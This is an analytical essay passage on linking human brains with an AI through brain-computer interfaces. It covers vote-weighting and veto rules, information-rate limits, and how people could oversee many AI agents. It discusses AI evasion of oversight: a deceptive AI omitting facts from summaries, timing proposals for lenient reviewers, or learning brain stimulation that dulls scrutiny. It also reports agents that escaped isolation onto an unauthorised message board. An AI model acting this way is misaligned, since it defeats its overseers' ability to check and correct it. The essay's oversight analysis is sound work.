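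*Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* (Valeriani, Cinel and Poli, 2017) describes an early experiment that pooled the brain activity of up to 20 people who were telling cars from faces. The pooled signals outperformed one person, but groups of the same size without brain-computer interfaces always did better. In a later experiment, reported in *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making* (Poli, Valeriani and Cinel, 2014), people voted by pressing a button, and their EEG and response times only determined how much each vote counted. Groups using these weights beat a plain majority vote for the first time.

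The 2017 study is the most careful comparison with ordinary voting. Participants saw an Arctic scene for a quarter of a second and clicked to say whether there was a polar bear among the penguins. In one experiment, ten people working alone also stated how confident they were. The researchers then formed every possible group from the ten on a computer. Groups of two to nine did better with EEG-based weights than with a simple majority vote, but weighting votes by stated confidence would have given most of the same benefit without EEG. Compared with stated confidence, the EEG-based weights did better at four group sizes, equally well at two and worse at two. The four group sizes where they did better were all even, where a weight can break a tie.

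Valeriani and colleagues also let seven pairs communicate, and conclude that communication made decisions worse. Each person saw the partner's answer and confidence for two seconds and then answered again. Individuals in these pairs were wrong 34% of the time, against 23% for the ten people who worked alone on the same task, and their second answers were no better than their first. This doesn't show that talking is harmful, because the pairs were different people, they were already making more mistakes before they saw the partner's answer on a given trial, and briefly seeing an answer and a confidence rating is very different from having a conversation. The more useful finding may be that the pairs' stated confidence barely tracked whether they were right, while the EEG-based estimate still did.

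None of these experiments shows a group with a neural link beating the same people talking freely.

### How much a vote should count

Suppose three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 42.2% of the time (0.75³), and exactly two are right another 42.2% of the time (3 × 0.75² × 0.25). So the majority is right 84.4% of the time.

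Equal votes waste information when some people are better judges than others. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand and errors are independent, the most accurate rule weights each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the voter is right. Someone who is right 90% of the time is right nine times for every mistake, so their vote multiplies the odds of the answer they choose by 9. A vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the designer can add up the weights on each side.

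The member who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and the two members who are right 60% of the time get 0.41 each. She therefore outvotes them even when they both disagree with her, which seems reasonable if she is that much more accurate.

If an AI that is right 99% of the time joins the group, its vote gets a weight of 4.60. Three people who are each right 75% of the time have weights of 1.10 each, or 3.30 together, so the AI outvotes them even when all three disagree with it. When they do, the odds are 99 to 27 that the AI is right, or about 79%. The best possible rule for these four voters is therefore to always follow the AI, which makes the group right 99% of the time, the same as the AI alone.

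The five engineers would have slightly more say. If each is right 75% of the time, they could overrule the AI only when all five disagree with it, which would happen about once in 300 decisions. That would raise the system's accuracy from 99% to 99.1%. The engineer who knows about the basement could not overrule the AI even with three colleagues on her side.

So a rule that a designer tunes only for accuracy can leave people connected but with no influence on the decision. The formula treats the AI's errors as random, but if an AI pursues a goal that its users don't share, its errors will cluster in the decisions where the goals diverge. A 99% record on past questions is weak evidence about those decisions. The main reason to keep people involved is to catch such cases, and the formula leaves out that benefit.

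A better rule would weight each voter separately for each question. The same AI might be right only 70% of the time about the state of old basements, which gives it a weight of 0.85 there. If the engineer is right 90% of the time about a site she used to work at, her warning wins. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested this kind of weighting on image classification and on forecasting in neuroscience. They argue that people who do worse than a language model overall can still improve a joint decision if everyone's confidence matches how often they are right, and if people and machine find different questions difficult. In a shared-mind interface, it would be hard to check whether the AI's confidence matched its accuracy if the AI supplied its own confidence figure, so an overconfident AI would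 keep its weight.

Several projects have put an AI on a team whose human members use BCIs. In *Multimodal collaborative brain-computer interfaces aid human-machine team decision-making in a pandemic scenario* (2022), Valeriani, O'Flynn and colleagues had people and an artificial agent judge which areas were dangerous, and decoded confidence and trust from brain scans and EEG. A 2022 review, *The present and future of neural interfaces*, cites early results on face recognition in which such mixed teams may have been more accurate than people or AI alone. UMass Chan Medical School's *Farid Hamzei-Sichani, Assistant Professor of Neurological Surgery* describes a more ambitious project, which aims to make artificial agents equal team members that state how confident they are and abstain when their performance degrades. Giving every member one vote, including the AI, would protect the people's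 influence, but it would make decisions somewhat less accurate if the AI were very accurate.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

All of this arithmetic assumes that people's errors are independent. If three people who are each right 75% of the time always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right 75% of the time, so two of them add nothing. Even partly shared errors greatly reduce the benefit of adding people. When n people average their estimates of a quantity, such as the depth of the water, and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, five people are equivalent to about 1.7 independent people, and no group, however large, is equivalent to more than two.

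An AI that advises everyone in a group can lead them all into the same mistake. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) gave people a virtual-reality task in which they viewed the ground from a drone in poor light and judged whether objects were targets. An AI marked each object red or blue to show its own judgement, and the researchers made some of these cues wrong. When the cue was right, the majority vote of a simulated team of eight was correct 99% of the time. When it was wrong, the average person was correct 43.5% of the time and the majority vote only 42.6%. Adding people didn't help because most of them had followed the same wrong cue.

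The EEG did help. When the cue was wrong, a rule that used only brain activity from before the button press was right 68.3% of the time. Baker and colleagues think the visual part of the brain still registered what was there, even when the person went along with the AI. Over all trials in poor light, weights that combined EEG with stated confidence gave 93.3% accuracy, against 91.1% for stated confidence alone and 89.4% for a majority vote of the same people. These results are probably the best argument in this section for reading brain signals, since a typed vote would have lost that information. They also mean that the system would sometimes overrule the answer every member gave, based on signals none of them had chosen to send.

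*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 17 operators, compared an AI that gave its opinion immediately with a slower, more accurate one. When the fast AI gave wrong advice, individual accuracy fell to 50.2%, and the accuracy of teams of eight levelled off at 74.1%. The slow AI gave people time to form their own view first. When its advice was wrong, individuals were right 61.1% of the time, and teams of eight reached 100%.

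That last figure looks too good. Eight independent voters who are each right 61.1% of the time would reach about 73% by simple majority. Faster answers counted for more in the teams' votes, which may explain part of the gap. But the teams were simulated, and their 11.7 million decisions all came from the same 17 people, so the large number adds less certainty than it seems to, and the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

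A shared-mind interface would give members many more reasons to make the same mistakes, because they would see the same AI's plan, receive each other's half-formed impressions, and perhaps depend on one translator model. The monkeys' brain activity grew more alike as they practised, which helped them because they had to move one arm together. If the same happened to five people trying to work out whether a basement is flooded, they would have fewer independent opinions.

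One remedy is to collect everyone's judgement privately before the link opens. This takes time, though, and the link's main appeal is its speed. *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making* (Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that can give a group decision at any moment after the fastest member has voted. The decision improves the longer the group can wait. A linked group could use a similar system and wait longer before steps that are hard to undo.

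### Judgements and wishes

A rule for combining people's signals has to treat judgements of fact differently from preferences. Whether the basement is flooded has a right answer, so each person's judgement can be weighted by how often they are right. That weighting makes no sense for a preference, such as whether the hospital or the waterworks should get power first, because there may be no right answer even among people who agree on every fact. Combining judgements of fact can also cause problems when one judgement depends on another.

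Three engineers agree that a crew should repair a substation today only if its basement is dry and a crew is free. They disagree about the facts:

| | Is the basement dry? | Is a crew free? | Repair it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority believes that the basement is dry and that a crew is free, but also that the repair should not go ahead. The group contradicts itself even though each engineer is consistent, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that any voting rule that accepts every consistent set of opinions, treats all members alike and handles every question in the same way will sometimes produce a group position that is incomplete or contradicts itself.

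Someone has to choose whether the group votes on the reasons or on the conclusion. The repair goes ahead if the AI polls the reasons and draws the conclusion itself, but not if it polls the conclusion. In a meeting, Ben and Carla would notice that they both opposed the repair, but if the link collected only their views about basements and crews, they might not find out until the crew had left.

Combining people's wishes raises a similar problem. Suppose Ana ranks the hospital first, then the waterworks, then a housing estate. Ben ranks the waterworks first, then the estate, then the hospital. Carla ranks the estate first, then the hospital, then the waterworks. Two of the three prefer the hospital to the waterworks, two prefer the waterworks to the estate, and two prefer the estate to the hospital. Whichever plan the group picks, a majority prefers another one. If the group votes on two options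 at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes decides the winner.

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem generalises this. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's choice between two options should depend only on how members rank those two. No single member's ranking should always prevail. An AI serving a group that is choosing among three or more options therefore cannot simply compute what the group wants, because its designers have to give up one of these conditions.

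One way out is to measure how strongly people want things, not only how they rank them. But brain recordings provide no common unit for comparing the strength of different people's wishes. A stronger signal from Ana's electrodes than from Ben's could reflect where the surgeon placed them, or how excitable Ana is.

People may also misreport what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for AI in general. In an assistance game, an AI tries to serve a person whose values it has to learn from what the person does. In the multi-principal version, the AI serves several people with different values and tries to maximise the sum of their benefits. Each person then has a reason to exaggerate. If Ana values a plan at 3 and Ben values a rival plan at 5, the AI should choose Ben's, but Ana can get hers by claiming that it is worth 10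 to her.

They propose letting people show their preferences through work that affects their own results. In the version they analyse, people first choose among options and collect the benefits, so anyone who lies about their preferences gets less from this stage. The AI then acts on what it has inferred. Suppose that Ana loses 4 points for each shift she spends pretending to prefer a job, and gains 6 for each shift the AI later spends acting on the pretence. If she works two shifts and the AI works one, she loses 8 points and gains 6, so she does better by being honest. If she works one shift and the AI works ten, she loses 4 and gains 60. In a follow-up from the same year, Fickinger and colleagues showed that honesty can be the best strategy if people produce a large enough share of the benefits themselves. This requirement is a problem for a shared-mind interface, whose purpose is presumably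 to have a powerful AI do most of the work.

Members of the group can lie through a brain implant, because present decoders mostly detect deliberate attempts to act, and a member can attempt to send a false message as easily as a true one. An implant that read wishes directly would make lying harder, but it would also count passing impulses that the member would have rejected on reflection.

### Who can stop a step

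Rules also differ in how they handle objections. The table gives illustrative figures for five people reviewing steps that the AI proposes. The figures assume that each member independently notices a dangerous step 60% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound one 10% of the time, and that the decoder misses 10% of signals.

| Rule | What stops a step | Dangerous steps stopped | Sound steps stopped |
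|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Three members object | 57% | Under 1% |
| Rotating authority | The member on duty objects | 54% | 9% |
| Quorum of two | Two members object | 86% | 7% |
| Single veto | Any member objects | 98% | 38% |
| Unanimity | Any member's approval is missing | Over 99% | 65% |

A majority rule rarely delays good work, but it lets through many dangers that only one or two people have noticed. When the group votes on preferences, the same two members can lose every time. Rotating authority gives everyone a turn, but only one person checks each step, so it suits choices about priorities better than choices about safety. An AI that controlled the timing of its proposals could also wait for the most lenient member's turn.

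If decoding were perfect, letting any member veto a step would be equivalent to requiring everyone to approve it. When the decoder misses a signal, however, a missed objection lets a step go ahead under the veto rule, while a missed approval stops it under the unanimity rule. With five people and an imperfect decoder, missed approvals stop steps constantly. Members who had to approve every step that often would probably start approving without looking.

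The quorum of two does well in the table, but it would not let the engineer who knows about the basement stop the plan, because nobody else has her information. She could stop it alone only under a veto, a unanimity rule, or a rotation in which she happened to be on duty. That suggests letting any one member veto steps that are dangerous and hard to reverse, and using a majority or rotation to set the order of priorities. A veto has drawbacks, though. A member could block everything until the others gave her district priority, and stopping is not always safe during a blackout, because the hospital remains without power while the group waits.

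The figures also assume that the five members notice dangers independently of one another. If they always noticed the same things, the veto would stop only about 60% of dangerous steps, no more than one attentive person would.

### Who sets the rule

In the experiments, researchers chose the rule for combining signals, except that BrainNet's Receivers worked out for themselves whom to trust. Software increasingly does part of the choosing. The rats' decoder could readjust its weights every 10 or 15 trials. Salvatore, Valeriani and colleagues used an optimisation program to set each participant's weight (*Optimized Collaborative Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhancing Face Recognition*, 2022). Leaving someone out of a group is the same as giving them a weight of zero, and Si, Wang and colleagues studied which people to include (*Group-member selection for RSVP-based collaborative brain-computer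 interfaces*, 2024).

All of this is harmless when the task is spotting a face, but in a shared-mind interface, whoever set the weights would decide whose objections mattered. The AI is the obvious candidate for keeping the weights up to date, but its records would be one-sided. If the group follows the AI and the plan works tolerably well, nobody learns whether the overruled engineer's alternative would have worked better. A low weight might also lead to an even lower one, though nobody has tested this in people. The monkeys' signals faded for movements they didn't control. If people's signals did the same, a member with little influence would produce weaker signals, and a program that gave clearer signals more weight would reduce her influence again.

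Hildt (2019), in *Multi-Person Brain-To-Brain Interfaces*, argues that members should be able to control what they receive and from whom, perhaps with something like the block buttons on social media. She also warns that in a large network it will often be unclear where information came from. Blocking protects the person who does it, but it changes the combination rule for everyone else. If four engineers mute the fifth because they find her warnings tiresome, she loses most of her chance to persuade anyone, even though she still has a formal vote.

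The power to change the rule therefore matters at least as much as the rule. If a majority can abolish a veto, it will do so once it wants something badly enough. For the veto to last, weakening it would have to require everyone's consent, and the AI could have no vote on the change and no ability to alter the weights by itself. Each engineer would also need to see her current weight in a record the AI couldn't edit, such as a printed log, and compare it with last week's.

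## How much information can pass between the brains and the AI

A veto only helps if the engineer has time to see what she is vetoing. That depends on how fast she can take in the AI's plan and respond. Advocates of the merge expect neural links to speed up both enormously. The best implants of 2026 let a person send information about as fast as an able-bodied person can with a mouse, and nobody has come close to sending information into a brain as fast as people read.

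### Counting bits

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three such questions, so it conveys three bits. An interface's information transfer rate is the number of bits per second that a person conveys through it, after a deduction for errors.

Researchers often calculate it with a formula by Jonathan Wolpaw, a pioneer of BCI research, and his colleagues. The number of bits per selection is

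B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))

where N is the number of options and P is the chance that the interface registers the one the person meant. Suppose the engineer picks one of eight substations, and the interface gets it right 90% of the time. The first term is 3, and the other two take away 0.14 and 0.61, which leaves 2.25 bits. If each selection takes a second and a half, she is sending 1.5 bits per second. An interface that guessed at random would be right one time in eight, and the formula would give it zero.

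The formula assumes that all options are equally likely, which is a poor fit for language. After "the basement is floo", the remaining letters add almost no information. A letter picked at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about one, because the preceding text makes it easier to predict. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives a rate of 1.5 bits per second for a handwriting implant that produced 90 characters a minute. At 4.7 bits per letter, the rate would be 7.

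Cursor tests usually use a different scoring rule, in which each wrong click cancels a correct one. On a grid of 1,024 squares, a correct click counts as about 10 bits, so a user who makes one correct click per second and no mistakes scores about 10 bits per second.

### The fastest links so far

The table compares implant results reported in 2026 with what people do without an implant. One implant typing result comes from Jude and colleagues (2026), as described in Smithsonian Magazine, and the other implant figures are Neuralink's own. The range for mouse users is also Neuralink's, as reported by Tesla North, and the figures for ordinary typing and speech are from Zheng and Meister. In the last column, the figures for typing and speech with an implant are converted at five letters per word and one bit per letter, with no deduction for errors.

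| Task | Who | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Neuralink's record holder | – | 11.3 |
| Cursor | Able-bodied mouse user | – | 8–10 |
| Typing | Fastest Neuralink participants | 40 | 3.3 |
| Typing | Faster participant in Jude and colleagues' study | 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing | Skilled typist | 120 | 10 |
| Speech | Neuralink participant | 75 | 6.3 |
| Speech | Person narrating a presentation | 160 | 13 |

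Neuralink announced the cursor record on 2 October 2026 in a post that ETV Bharat (2026) quotes. The company claims the record is higher than most able-bodied people's scores, but nobody independent has checked this. CHIP's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns that laboratories use different tasks and count differently, so ranking devices by bits per second doesn't mean much.

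The speech figure comes from one participant's first week, with an error rate of 5.8%, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). Jude and colleagues' participants typed by attempting 30 different finger movements, each of which selected a key. The faster participant typed 110 characters a minute with 95% accuracy, not much slower than people of that age text. The other typed 47 characters a minute with 81% accuracy. One of the researchers suggests that the number and position of the sensors may explain part of the gap.

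The cursor figure looks much better than the typing figures partly because a cursor test uses random targets. If the record holder sustained 11.3 bits per second on an on-screen keyboard with 32 keys, each key would take five bits, giving about 27 words a minute. The typist reaches 120 words a minute at 10 bits per second because practice lets them exploit the predictability of English. A language model can do something similar for an implant user by filling in likely letters. The words then come faster, but the user sends no more information, and more of the text is the model's guess.

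Much of Neuralink's recent progress has been in reliability. The signals from an implant drift, so participants had to spend an average of about 55 minutes a week recalibrating their decoders. The company trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings to find patterns that stay stable despite the drift. CHIP reports that some participants now need ten minutes a week, and that in one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after its last calibration. For a linked group, this may matter more than a slightly higher data rate, since five people would otherwise have to keep five decoders calibrated.

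Paradromics reports a much higher rate for its own implant, more than 200 bits per second, in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026). The same paper estimates about 10 bits per second for electrodes on the brain's surface and about 1 for electrodes in the brain's veins. But this was a preclinical test of the device, so it shows how much information the hardware can pick up, not how fast a person can decide what to send. Paradromics measured the 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and a little over 100 with a delay of 11 milliseconds. A longer delay gives the decoder more neural activity to work with, so there is a trade-off between a high rate and a quick response.

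The data rates of scalp and other external sensors are harder to compare. Hafi and colleagues cite 6 to 12 bits per second for systems without surgery, which would put them level with Neuralink. Such high rates usually come from asking the user to look at one of many flickering targets, as BrainNet's players did with two, so they depend on good eyesight and a set of options prepared in advance. Meta trained its Brain2Qwerty v2 decoder on about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers, who each spent ten hours in a scanner that measures the brain's magnetic field. The volunteers were typing during the scans, so the decoder recovered what their fingers were already typing.

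### Writing to a brain

Interfaces send information into the brain far more slowly than they read it out. BrainNet's magnetic pulses carried at most one bit each and came eight seconds apart, so they delivered at most about 0.1 bits per second. By Zheng and Meister's estimate, listening to someone talk delivers about 13 bits per second, and reading English delivers between 28 and 45.

Implants in the eye have had the most ambitious task. In some kinds of blindness the light-sensitive cells die but the nerve fibres behind them survive, so companies put electrodes in the eye to stimulate those fibres with signals from a video camera. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work every patient was still legally blind, and that the main companies had gone out of business, leaving people with implants that no longer worked. They think it was a mistake to try to deliver a raw image, because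 the person only needs a few bits per second about what is in front of them, and a computer that describes the scene aloud can provide those without surgery. The same doubt applies to Neuralink's Blindsight, which would also deliver an image, but one stage further into the brain.

Part of the difficulty is that electrical stimulation is crude. In *Prosthetic connectivity*, Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt) points out that an electrode can either activate the neurons around it or leave them alone, whereas a real nerve fibre can have different effects at each of its connections. He is also unsure whether electrodes can send inhibitory signals, which suppress a neuron's firing. The plan for trained thought-sharing described earlier assumes much finer stimulation.

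Better electrodes might not let people read faster. Benson-Tilsen imagines sending a whole paragraph into the brain as one fixed pattern. He suspects this could be like having memorised the paragraph, so the person would still have to go through it a piece at a time to get anything out of it. He is more hopeful about data that no screen can display well, such as the internal activity of a neural network, which would look like static. A person might learn to use such data if each part always arrived at the same neurons, though nobody has tried this.

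Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* that copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else would not make that person a pianist, because the pattern would have to fit the new person's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might speed up practice but couldn't replace it. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract concepts are easier to write into a brain than skills.

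The five engineers would therefore do best, for now, with implants that only record and an AI that answers on a screen.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimate that people act on about 10 bits of information per second, whatever they are doing. They based the estimate on earlier studies and ran no new experiments, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. They count how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, including only the differences that matter to the task. For example, a skilled typist hits 10 keys a second, which at one bit per letter makes 10 bits per second. How hard the typist hits each key isn't counted, because it doesn't change the text.

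Slow fingers might explain the typist's result, but some competitions separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits per second. The rate is about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits and about 7 for playing Tetris.

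The senses take in far more information than a person uses. The colour-sensitive cells of one eye can pass on about 1.6 billion bits per second, and a person uses something like one bit in every 100 million. Even a single neuron in the cortex can carry about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. Zheng and Meister don't know why billions of neurons together do no better. They note that people follow one train of thought at a time, and that chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, though considering them all at once would obviously help.

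The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, quoted in Zimmer (2024), objects that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals for standing, walking and recovering from a trip. Including them, he argues, would make the rate vastly higher. Paradromics calculates that describing the body's posture takes about 465 bits per second if 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions and the body updates them 10 times a second. That is an upper limit, because joints move together and rarely jump from one position to another. Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks, which matter most here because reviewing an AI's plan is a conscious task. Paradromics, which has a commercial interest in high rates, likewise concludes that the mind may be slower than the body and doubts that faster input and output would let people transcend their limits.

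Zheng and Meister's own list also includes rates well above 10 bits per second. Speech in 17 languages is listed at 39, reading at up to 45, and recognising objects at 30 to 50. They say that the speech figure ignores much of the redundancy in language, and that they claim only the right order of magnitude. A range of about 5 to 50 bits per second seems safer.

Jiang points out that nearly all these measurements come from people using their bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas that is never expressed. The cube and card results are weak evidence against such a stream, but competitors still had to prove later what they had memorised. Only a good enough interface could settle whether it exists. Jiang nevertheless expects gains to shrink as interfaces improve, because much of what looks like rich behaviour comes from the body and surroundings filling in the details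 of a few slow decisions.

### Whether a faster link would help

Musk's complaint about slow thumbs supports giving healthy people implants only if the brain can send information faster than thumbs can type it. In 2024, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he predicted 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit within about five years. At one bit per letter, a megabit per second is about 200,000 words per second. Merge Labs seems to be counting on a similar gain in speed from ultrasound, since healthy customers would have little reason to want a device that only matched a keyboard.

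Zheng and Meister call the belief in a faster inner stream "the Musk illusion". A person could do or think any of about a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as if they could do them all, but they will do only one. Zheng and Meister suggested that Musk use a telephone, because they predicted that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second.

The prediction has held up fairly well so far. The best of three participants in a 2017 Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Arbaugh reached 9.51 in 2024 with only 15% of his electrodes working, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. Two years later, with a better implant and a model trained on 50,000 hours of data, the record is only 19% higher than his.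 If electrodes were the main limit on cursor control, Arbaugh should have been much further behind the current record.

This isn't conclusive, because these users were all steering a mouse-like cursor, and mouse users level off at about the same speed. Neuralink is now testing a cursor that jumps straight to the intended target. If users reached 30 or 40 bits per second with it, that would be evidence against the critics' view.

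The link is clearly the bottleneck for people who can't speak. A participant who manages 75 words a minute would gain a great deal from reaching 160. Healthy engineers can already talk at 160, so an implant could do much for them only if their inner stream of thought runs faster than speech.

Advocates can point out that the brain holds useful information that people never express. In the drone experiments by Baker and colleagues, when the AI's cue was wrong, brain activity identified targets better than the operators' own answers did. Jiang expects that more electrodes would reveal many such signals, including moods, words a person considered and dropped, and actions they prepared and then cancelled. But these signals count as a person's own statements only once that person has recognised and approved them, which happens at human speed. Skipping the approval would make the link faster, but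 the AI would then be acting on its interpretation of the members' brain activity instead of on their decisions. Beyond a certain point, a wider channel gives the AI more information about the members without increasing how much they can deliberately communicate.

A commenter under *We have to Upgrade*, a forum post arguing that people must enhance themselves to survive advanced AI, thinks the speed of human thought is the more likely bottleneck. The commenter argues that an AI trying to help will understand what people mean when they speak, so it doesn't need a neural link, and that an AI people don't trust shouldn't have read and write access to their brains. This argument leaves out the case where people aren't sure which kind of AI they have, in which a read-only link might still be useful. The commenter also expects that enhanced people could keep up with AI for only a few weeks or months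 once it started improving itself, and that enhancement would have to prove worthwhile by improving early decisions.

### Electrodes and dead neurons

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen estimates that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and that making one person much better at solving problems by adding links within their brain would probably take more than a million. Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes are about a thousandth of that. If joining two people takes only a hundredth as many connections, as he suggests, it would take roughly 10,000, about ten times what Neuralink has now. These numbers are guesses about intelligence and don't measure how many bits an AI could receive.

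According to McGill's *2026 Annual Report*, Neuralink plans to reach more than 3,000 channels by 2026, 10,000 by 2027 and 25,000 by 2028. The report is a weak source because it is a self-published newsletter. The clinical implants it describes still have 1,024 channels, and even 25,000 would be one fortieth of a million.

Brain damage may limit the number of connections more than manufacturing does. Benson-Tilsen uses the term "butcher number" for the number of neurons an electrode kills for each one it records, and he says it is currently above one. With a thousand electrodes, the loss is negligible in a cortex of about 16 billion neurons. He worries that installing millions of connections might destroy about 0.1% of the cortex, or 16 million neurons, which he thinks could be too many. An implant with a million connections would kill that many if each connection killed 16 neurons. Surgeons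 would also have to put electrodes in the regions a person uses for the hardest thinking, where losses could matter most.

More electrodes can still make the link more dependable, though they would not make the person any faster. Jiang points out that a decoder may need an enormous amount of raw data to recover even a slow decision reliably, because the brain spreads the decision over many noisy neurons.

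### What ten people could read

People who oversee AI have to read its output as well as answer it. For example, ten people who each read 300 words a minute can cover 3,000 words a minute if no two of them read the same text. If a thousand AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) each write 50 words a second, they produce 3,000,000 words a minute, so the group can read 0.1% of the output.

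If a neural link made everyone read ten times faster, the group would see 1% of the agents' output. That speedup is a generous assumption, since the link would have to take people to 3,000 words a minute, and Zheng and Meister note that speed readers already lose comprehension at around 700. Buying enough computing power to run 10,000 agents instead of 1,000 would be much easier than upgrading ten brains, and it would put the group back at 0.1%.

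A real case from July 2026 was smaller but had a worse outcome. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. If these averaged 100 words, which is a guess, they came to 7 million words. Ten people splitting the reading would need about 39 hours each. A linked group could therefore have read the whole record in a working week, but reading faster wouldn't have helped if they didn't know to look for a message board that the agents weren't supposed to have.

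niplav's constant-factor argument puts the problem in general terms. A neural link multiplies what people can do by some fixed number, while the speed and number of AI systems can keep growing, so any fixed advantage eventually runs out. If the agents' output doubled every six months, a tenfold faster link would buy about 20 months. That could still be valuable if the most dangerous decisions fell within those months. It wouldn't be a permanent solution, even if the AI kept its slow human partners in the system, which is a separate question.

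The argument is weaker if people don't have to read everything. Suppose one message in a thousand contains a sign of trouble that a reader would recognise. At 100 words a message, the ten people read 30 messages a minute. By reading messages at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such message within 100 minutes, despite seeing only 0.1% of the total. Sampling works well for detecting misbehaviour that many agents share or that one agent repeats, but it would almost certainly miss a single dangerous message among millions.

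The best reply to niplav is that the AI can read the agents' output and tell people what matters. An honest summary of 3,000 words a minute, drawn from the agents' 3,000,000, would be far more useful than a random sample of the same length. But it would leave out 999 of every 1,000 words, and whatever writes the summary decides which ones, so a deceptive AI could hide something just by omitting it.

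The group could check the summary against the original messages. Suppose the AI leaves out one important message from the 30,000 that the agents write in a minute. If the ten people spend that minute on spot checks, they have a 0.1% chance of finding it. A link that lets them read ten times faster would raise the chance to 1%. A second AI could check every message, but then the group would have to trust that AI too, or at least trust that the two would not leave out the same thing.

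## What the AI could do to the people it writes to

An engineer who distrusts the AI's summary can go back to the original messages. If the AI can also stimulate her brain, it might make her less inclined to check, and she would have no original to compare her changed mood with. No current device can do this on demand. But a two-way link works by learning how a particular brain responds to stimulation, and a system would need the same knowledge to change someone's mind.

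### How the loop learns

*Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2020) divides the work of a two-way link into stages. When reading, signals pass from the electrodes through a decoder to an application, and writing reverses that order. The application sets a general aim, such as drawing the engineer's attention to one substation. Software, possibly a learned model, then plans which stimulators fire, how often and when. The device converts the plan into voltages and delivers them. The electrodes can record the brain's response before the next pulse.

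That last recording makes the link useful, because nobody can work out in advance which pulses will make this engineer see a flicker on the left of her imagined map. The system has to try something, read the result and adjust. According to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, some controllers for adaptive deep brain stimulation already learn each patient's settings this way. However, they only try to keep the patient's symptoms under control.

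In a shared-mind interface, the same method could have a much broader target. Suppose the designers reward the AI when the engineers accept its plans without delay. The AI can vary where the flicker appears, how strong it is, and how soon it follows a colleague's message. If an engineer objects to 30% of steps under one variant and 20% under another, a standard statistical test would need about 290 steps under each variant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one step a minute, that takes just under ten hours. If all five engineers review every step and react alike, it takes about two hours.

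This would happen even if the AI had no reason of its own to influence anyone. It would get the same reward whether the plans had become clearer or the engineer had become less critical, since either could lead to fewer objections. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* also warns that a controller that keeps learning can drift away from the behaviour its makers tested, and that neither patient nor clinician can see why it chose a particular pulse.

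### Four kinds of influence

The AI could misread a member, supply thoughts she did not have, change her mood or preferences, or control what she learns about her colleagues.

The system can misread a person without any bad intent. Its decoder can be confidently wrong when she is tired, has changed medication or has ageing electrodes. If the link only records, she sees the wrong word on a screen and corrects it. If it also stimulates, the system may respond to its own mistake by stimulating her, and it then reads her reaction. Testing a decoder for such errors is harder than it seems. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) examined decoders that recognise imagined movements from EEG. A mathematical certificate guaranteed a limit on how much small disturbances to the signal could change a decoder's output. The certificate remained valid for all nine people tested, but the limit was too loose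 to prevent errors, and the worst disturbances of that size cut one decoder's accuracy by 25.7%.

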